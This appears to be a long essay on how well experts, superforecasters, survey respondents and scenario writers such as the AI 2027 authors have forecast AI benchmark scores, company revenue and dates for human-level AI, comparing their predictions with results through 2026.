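| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool a program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had also assigned probabilities to other scores. On MATH and MMLU, they had given almost no probability to scores as high as the actual results.

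The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose makers published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, how accurate a forecast looks on any one day depends heavily on luck. The forecasters were partly unlucky, but they should have allowed for a jump.

Steinhardt considered whether he had simply recruited poor forecasters. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They had given roughly a 75% chance that it would still be below 50.3%. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some of its forecasters look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, said that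 this probably made little difference on MATH, because even without the limit he would very likely have given so high a score less than a 5% chance.

Experts might well have done worse. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

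*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

For the second round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with his reasons, and they were good. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was only moderately above the middle. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH than the year before, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt concluded in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that experts can forecast fairly well if they have some practice and a reason to try, and that their remarks in hallway conversations had been a poor guide to how well they can forecast.

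He also thought that most novices don't realise how wide a range must be to contain the answer 95% of the time. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini demonstrated overconfidence with an online game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). Players estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of a series of questions correctly, and because the model already existed, their forecasts could be checked immediately. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily, and some players learned at the end that they would have done better by leaving every answer at 50%. The game shows that people can be badly wrong about what a current system can do, but it doesn't measure how overconfident people are in general, because Carlini chose the questions himself. In a 2025 essay, Carlini urged people to put very wide error bars on the future of language models.

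### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best direct comparison of experts with superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some summaries swap the two numbers). The experts specialised in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or risks to humanity in general.

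The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could change their forecasts again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

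Four of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI's abilities. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
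| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Some of them seem to have missed recent news. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament, after having more time and seeing the experts' arguments.

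Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the questions were about other subjects, such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, so the superforecasters' errors about AI didn't make them worse forecasters overall.

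A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than both groups. Their average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would place it in the bottom 3% of the tournament. So expertise or forecasting skill clearly helped, although individuals still did worse than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

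In 2025 the statistician and professional forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the institute, which runs a benchmark comparing the two, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. If so, Cowen was right and Silver's estimate was about a decade too long.

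### Enthusiasts predict 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Most had heard about the survey on social media or from the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which makes them much more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

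| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
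| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, even though the year brought enormous changes. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to about 72%. People who replied later knew these scores, which gave them some help.

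The forecasters overestimated both SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about technology. Some expected high scores, arguing that companies would train their models specifically for the benchmark and that scores usually reach their ceiling soon after they start to climb quickly. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and isn't sure why scores stopped at about 81%. Most who expected public concern to rise sharply thought that many people would lose their jobs to AI or that more people would worry about its safety.

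Their largest error was about revenue. Part of it came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold.

The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, each for a different category of risk. OpenAI dropped one category during the year. The median forecaster put the chances of an increase in the other three at 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three happened. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The 30% was for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because many respondents doubted that AI could help people without much training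 to create such a threat.

The survey gives little evidence that enthusiasts did well on benchmarks because they expect everything to happen fast and 2025 was a fast year. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff members, who are known for expecting very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each of them did worst on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress.

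### The panel's forecasts come due

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel about once a month since the summer of 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Some of its forecasts were for the end of 2025, and results have already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd, a panel member, compared these forecasts with results up to October 2026.

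| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most of the panel said less) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% or more by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
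| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

The FrontierMath row allows a rare comparison between the panel and AI Digest's readers. Around the end of 2024, the readers predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were right. More than half a year later, most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The experts had more information but forecast less accurately. One benchmark is not enough to show that enthusiasts are generally better forecasters, but the result is strange if expertise matters most.

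LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. When surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert did not expect an AI to score 33% on it until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

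This miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the hard set then contained only 15 problems. When the experts answered, the four best models had solved one each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and a forecaster who expected steady progress could easily be off by several problems. Even so, the experts expected progress to be much too slow, since their forecast of 14% means about two problems solved by the end of 2026.

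The third row concerns the task-length measure of METR, a group that evaluates AI. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate drops below a chosen level. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this on 20 April 2026, the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The institute acknowledged that this was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October.

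Todd concluded from this that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and that only company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. The tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but the newer evidence is less clear. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete slightly longer tasks by the end of the year than the median expert did. Over nine months, superforecasters' average rating of how much AI will affect society by 2040 also rose about twice as much as experts' did, while the public's barely moved. Perhaps good forecasters who start out knowing little about AI catch up only after its progress has surprised them a few times.

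### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey without being very accurate. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the real figure.

In January 2026 she turned to tasks that are easier to picture than a benchmark score. She chose five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her assessment of AI's progress on these tasks.

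| Field | 80% task | Position in August | 20% task | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
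| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done, with perfect scores | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics and about on schedule in organising and video.

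Her probabilities look good so far. She expected about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones to be done by the end of December. By mid-August, two or three of the easier ones and perhaps one harder one were already done. Her estimate that progress was faster than she had predicted therefore depends mostly on how early the successes came. It also depends on her judgement and that of two AI models that helped her with the scoring, since there is no official test for tasks such as planning a birthday party.

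Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on its wording, as with the journal paper. AI had found results that were good enough, but when Cotra said so in public, several people replied that it could not yet explain them well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks.

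The investor-run State of AI Report has a longer record. Its writers publish about ten predictions every year and grade them the following year. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Publishing these grades is more honest than most commentary, but the predictions have no probabilities attached. Nobody can tell whether 33 out of 69 is good without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made, since bold predictions should fail more often than safe ones.

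### How close was "AI 2027"?

The best-known forecast of the period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI companies use their models to speed up AI research, which leads to machines far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It gives many figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing, so readers can compare its pace with real progress long before its final events are due. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not that these events would come later.

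In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on these figures was about 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, something that happens a year into the story would take about 18 months in reality. When they averaged every prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones first, they got 75%. In July they raised their main estimate to about 75% because they had more data. Todd gives a range of 70–90%.

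Some parts of the forecast were much further off than the forecast as a whole. On the blog Second Thoughts, readers argued about a figure of 17% for how much AI speeds up programmers. One of the graders replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of how large the speed-up had been at the start. The revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. In the story, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

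By the autumn, progress was ahead of the story on one measure, how much AI was speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if this is right, AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the story. METR's estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score, because METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

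The writers graded their own story, so they have a reason to be generous. But they chose to publish an unflattering 65%. Progress at three-quarters of the predicted speed means the story's dates were too early, but in 2025 most of the other forecasters here underestimated progress, often by a larger margin.

### Extending the trend

Simple trend extrapolation did better than individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament, and it would have helped in AI Digest's survey too. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and thinks they underestimated Cybench scores partly because some of them described how hard the test was and didn't look at how fast scores were rising.

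Forecasters do not always have a trend to extend, however. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH, and all of them had done badly. Anyone who extrapolated from those results would have predicted a score not much above 7%. Looking at other benchmarks would have been more useful. A reader of Steinhardt's article recalled that on LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

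Forecasters also have to choose which trend to continue. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one turned out to be right. He also treated progress at low scores as addition, when it is often closer to multiplication. After a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep multiplying for ever, because they can't exceed 100%, and progress usually slows as the remaining problems get harder.

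Even a sensible extrapolation can be too slow if progress speeds up again. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of December, a roughly fivefold increase. By early March, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, that forecast seemed clearly too conservative.

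### How many tests were there really?

AI Digest's readers came close on several of the survey's five benchmarks, but anyone who guessed correctly how much models would improve in 2025 would have done well on all five. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks largely rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. A model that is good at programming, for example, is usually good at mathematics and at using a computer too.

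For example, five forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence about a forecaster's general bias as 1.2 independent forecasts (5/(1 + 4 × 0.8)). Nobody has measured the correlation for these surveys, but it is probably high enough to matter.

The same objection applies to the tournament. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and language models also produced the Olympiad result. The experts' lead over the superforecasters on these four questions may reflect little more than one correct judgement, that language models would keep improving quickly. That judgement was important, and the superforecasters got it wrong, but it isn't four separate pieces of evidence that experts are better at forecasting AI.

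However, forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2022, AI companies' revenue in 2025 and AI's progress in programming in 2026. These errors share a cause, since companies earn more when their models improve, but it is hard to attribute them all to a single lucky breakthrough such as Minerva.

A separate objection is that a benchmark score may be a poor measure of how useful a model is. RE-Bench consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback on progress. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a model can beat the human experts on RE-Bench without being able to replace them. Task length has a similar weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows how long a task AI would have to manage before a company could do without its programmers, or whether any length would be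 enough. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns.

This may also explain why people who expected human-level AI early and people who expected it late did equally well in AI Digest's survey. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

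Revenue is evidence against the second half of that claim. Customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful, and they have paid far more than even the enthusiasts predicted. Yet the forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. The two results are compatible because $100 billion a year, though enormous for two young companies, is a very small part of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks forecasts of AI's practical effects were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from, and suggests collecting more.

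## How much does an expert's date for human-level AI tell us?

Most forecasts whose outcomes are known concern a single task or benchmark. Dates for human-level AI, meaning roughly machines that can do any work a person can, get far more attention. Nobody has built such a machine, so every date that has passed was too early, and nobody can check the later ones yet.

### The famous few and the cautious many

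In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that somebody would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. He meant one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. That year Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

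These dates are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. In 1972 Donald Michie, a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. Hardly any expected this within ten years. The rest were split fairly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years, so most did not expect such a machine before about 2022.

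The people who chose 20 years were wrong, and those who chose 50 were at least somewhat too early. It is too soon to judge the other answers. Michie's respondents probably knew no more about the future than Minsky did, but nobody had selected them for saying something striking.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of such dates as a group is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median answer if it was a survey. Michie's survey of 67 people therefore counted the same as one journalist's prediction.

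Experts' dates for human-level AI varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years were common. Many predictions also put it a similar number of years ahead. The range was 16 to 25 years for 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

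One cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but late enough that the researcher will have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions and found little support for it, as only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

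A prediction can resemble earlier failed ones and still be right. Predicting human-level AI in twenty years was wrong in 1965, but in 2010 the same prediction meant 2030, which many forecasters now consider reasonable or even late. The clustering of predictions around twenty years away does suggest that the people making them were not working from a common body of evidence, because such evidence should have shortened the expected wait as the decades passed.

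### The error in the spreadsheet

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. The published data had no column showing who was an expert, but it had one showing how each person had arrived at a date, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read "expert authority" as "expert". That label was on 62 predictions and not on the other 33, which matches the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper.

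The label "expert" meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, even if someone else made the prediction. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article quoted Minsky, counted as an expert. Good, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

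Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who had made them. One group came from researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim to build machines with broad human abilities.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the data are sparse. This removes the evidence that experts have no special knowledge, but it does not show that they know more. AGI researchers may give early dates simply because optimists tend to join the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection shifts the median date by about two decades.

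Two of the paper's findings still hold after the correction. Experts disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong by decades, and dates 10 to 25 years ahead are still popular in every group except "everyone else". AI Impacts considers the second pattern weak evidence of a habit, and knows of little evidence that bias causes it. It also points out that the dates can be informative as a group even if individual ones are badly wrong.

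The paper's explanation of why experts should struggle with this question doesn't depend on the spreadsheet either. Experts become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had that feedback on a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished steady work, whose length managers can often estimate, from new insights, which arrive unpredictably. Their example of a new insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

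### The same question in different words

Surveys avoid some of the problems of public statements, because the organisers choose the respondents and everyone answers set questions. But small changes to those questions can shift the answers by decades.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers in two ways when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 50%, and their median answer was 40 years. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Because researchers were assigned to the two versions at random, the second group's median should have been about 50%.

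The same thing happened in 2023. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those who gave a probability put the chance within 20 years at 30%. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years for people who gave probabilities.

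Forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even more. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This makes little sense if we take the definitions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people can also do the surgeon's job.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
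| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may explain it. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest case is likely to choose a later date. Another possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

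Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind, an easy mistake to make even though the wording excluded it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, for example, describes the occupation date as one that requires "economic deployment".

In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. The same survey therefore supports 19 years, 24 years (every task) or 93 years (every occupation), depending on the question. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question.

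### The 13-year shift

The date respondents gave for AI that can do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, but 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the second period, and respondents saw language models do several things they had expected to take years.

A change in who answered probably does not explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but people from the new and old venues gave similar answers. Different wording cannot explain the shift either, because both surveys used the same questions in the same two versions. The effect of wording makes it hard to know which date to believe, but it distorts comparisons between years much less.

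Respondents changed their minds much less about the earliest plausible date. In 2022 they gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2029, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2027. But the date by which they expected machines could do every occupation moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, which is hard to explain as a careful response to one year's news. When a date is that distant, a small change in how fast people expect AI to improve can move it by decades.

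### One survey, several headlines

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and got a different headline date, 2073. He gave equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations because he thought they ask about nearly the same event. He also used the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the average.

Suppose five experts put the chance of full automation by a certain year at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The average is 31%, but the median is 5%. A few confident people can raise the average a lot, and for later years a few firm doubters can hold it down. Averaging dates instead doesn't work, because a few extreme answers can swamp the rest. The mean number of years until machines would have an even chance of doing every occupation was about 784,000, because some respondents entered enormous numbers.

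Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is surer that a single year leaves out too much. In his analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. When he looked at occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so few experts gave answers near the median.

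His date of 2073 comes from the same answers as 2047 and 2116. The three dates differ because of choices about how to combine those answers, so 2073 is no more a finding about AI than the other two. Readers mostly hear about the earliest. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported 2047, the date for tasks, or 2116, the date for occupations. Six of those gave only 2047, and one gave both.

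### What experts say now

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI in its eighth survey round, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what people would cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

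The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to overlook. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. On these figures, the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. That is later than the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers, even though the panel's definition should be easier to meet because it leaves out physical work.

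Some people who follow AI full-time expect an important milestone next year. The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" story, has revised its forecasts several times.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI far more capable than people | 2027 the most likely single year |
| Around the end of 2025 | Superintelligence | Closer to 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
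| August 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (all who signed the update) |

The 2034 date comes from eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, which reported that the project had moved its dates later. In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

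The main reason for the November revision was METR's report on Anthropic, which drew on 11 weeks of interviews and work with internal data. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR's 95% range for the speedup was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

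METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the speed of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used this figure. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 at the low end of METR's alternative estimates. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence.

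Lifland and colleagues used these estimates in several simple extrapolations of when AI will replace the best AI researchers, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely on overlapping information about how AI is speeding up work at one or two companies.

Others moved their dates in the same month. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

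These dates are not directly comparable with the panel's 2050, because an AI system could take over AI research before any system outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project expects the first achievement to lead quickly to the second, because AI systems doing the research would build better AI. Most of the panel evidently doesn't expect this to happen so soon. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report, so the panel's next forecast may give an earlier date.

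### Does frequent revision show learning or noise?

Forecasters have to revise their forecasts as they learn, but a revision is suspicious when other people could have predicted its direction. If a forecaster says 30% today but already knows that next month's news will justify 40%, the forecast should be 40% now.

There is also a limit to how much justified revisions should add up to. An event with a probability of *p* eventually happens or doesn't, so a forecast that starts at *p* ends at 1 or 0. If every revision along the way is justified, the squares of the changes add up, on average, to

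*p*(1 − *p*)

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, the squares of the changes in the forecast should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 30% and up to 80% again has already reached 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.59. That can be bad luck on one question, but a forecaster who does it on many questions is reacting to noise.

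By this measure, a revision that sounds dramatic can be modest. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. The square of that change is about 0.02, whereas the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 15% should add up to about 0.13 by the time the question is settled. The author still calls the guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could change them even without news.

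Nobody can run this calculation for the AI Futures Project from its headline dates, because the milestone changed between updates. Its stated reasons for the April revision were partly measurement and partly impression. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite results from new models showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, but he lowered that to one-year tasks because a new model had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

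In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had barely changed and that better modelling had made them "somewhat more confident". Three months later they concluded that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. The chance of that happening by then was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong. They think the model was wrong, and they listed several possible reasons without settling on one.

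The project has at least moved its dates in both directions, whereas the larger groups have mostly moved one way. Surveyed researchers' date for AI being able to do every task went from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047, and the expert panel raised its rating of AI's likely effect on society. Two or three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that these groups revise too slowly, but they also underestimated most of the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026, so they probably do. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the people who revised their dates in November, asking why they needed METR to confirm what the companies had already said about their internal pace.

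### Does a good record show whom to trust?

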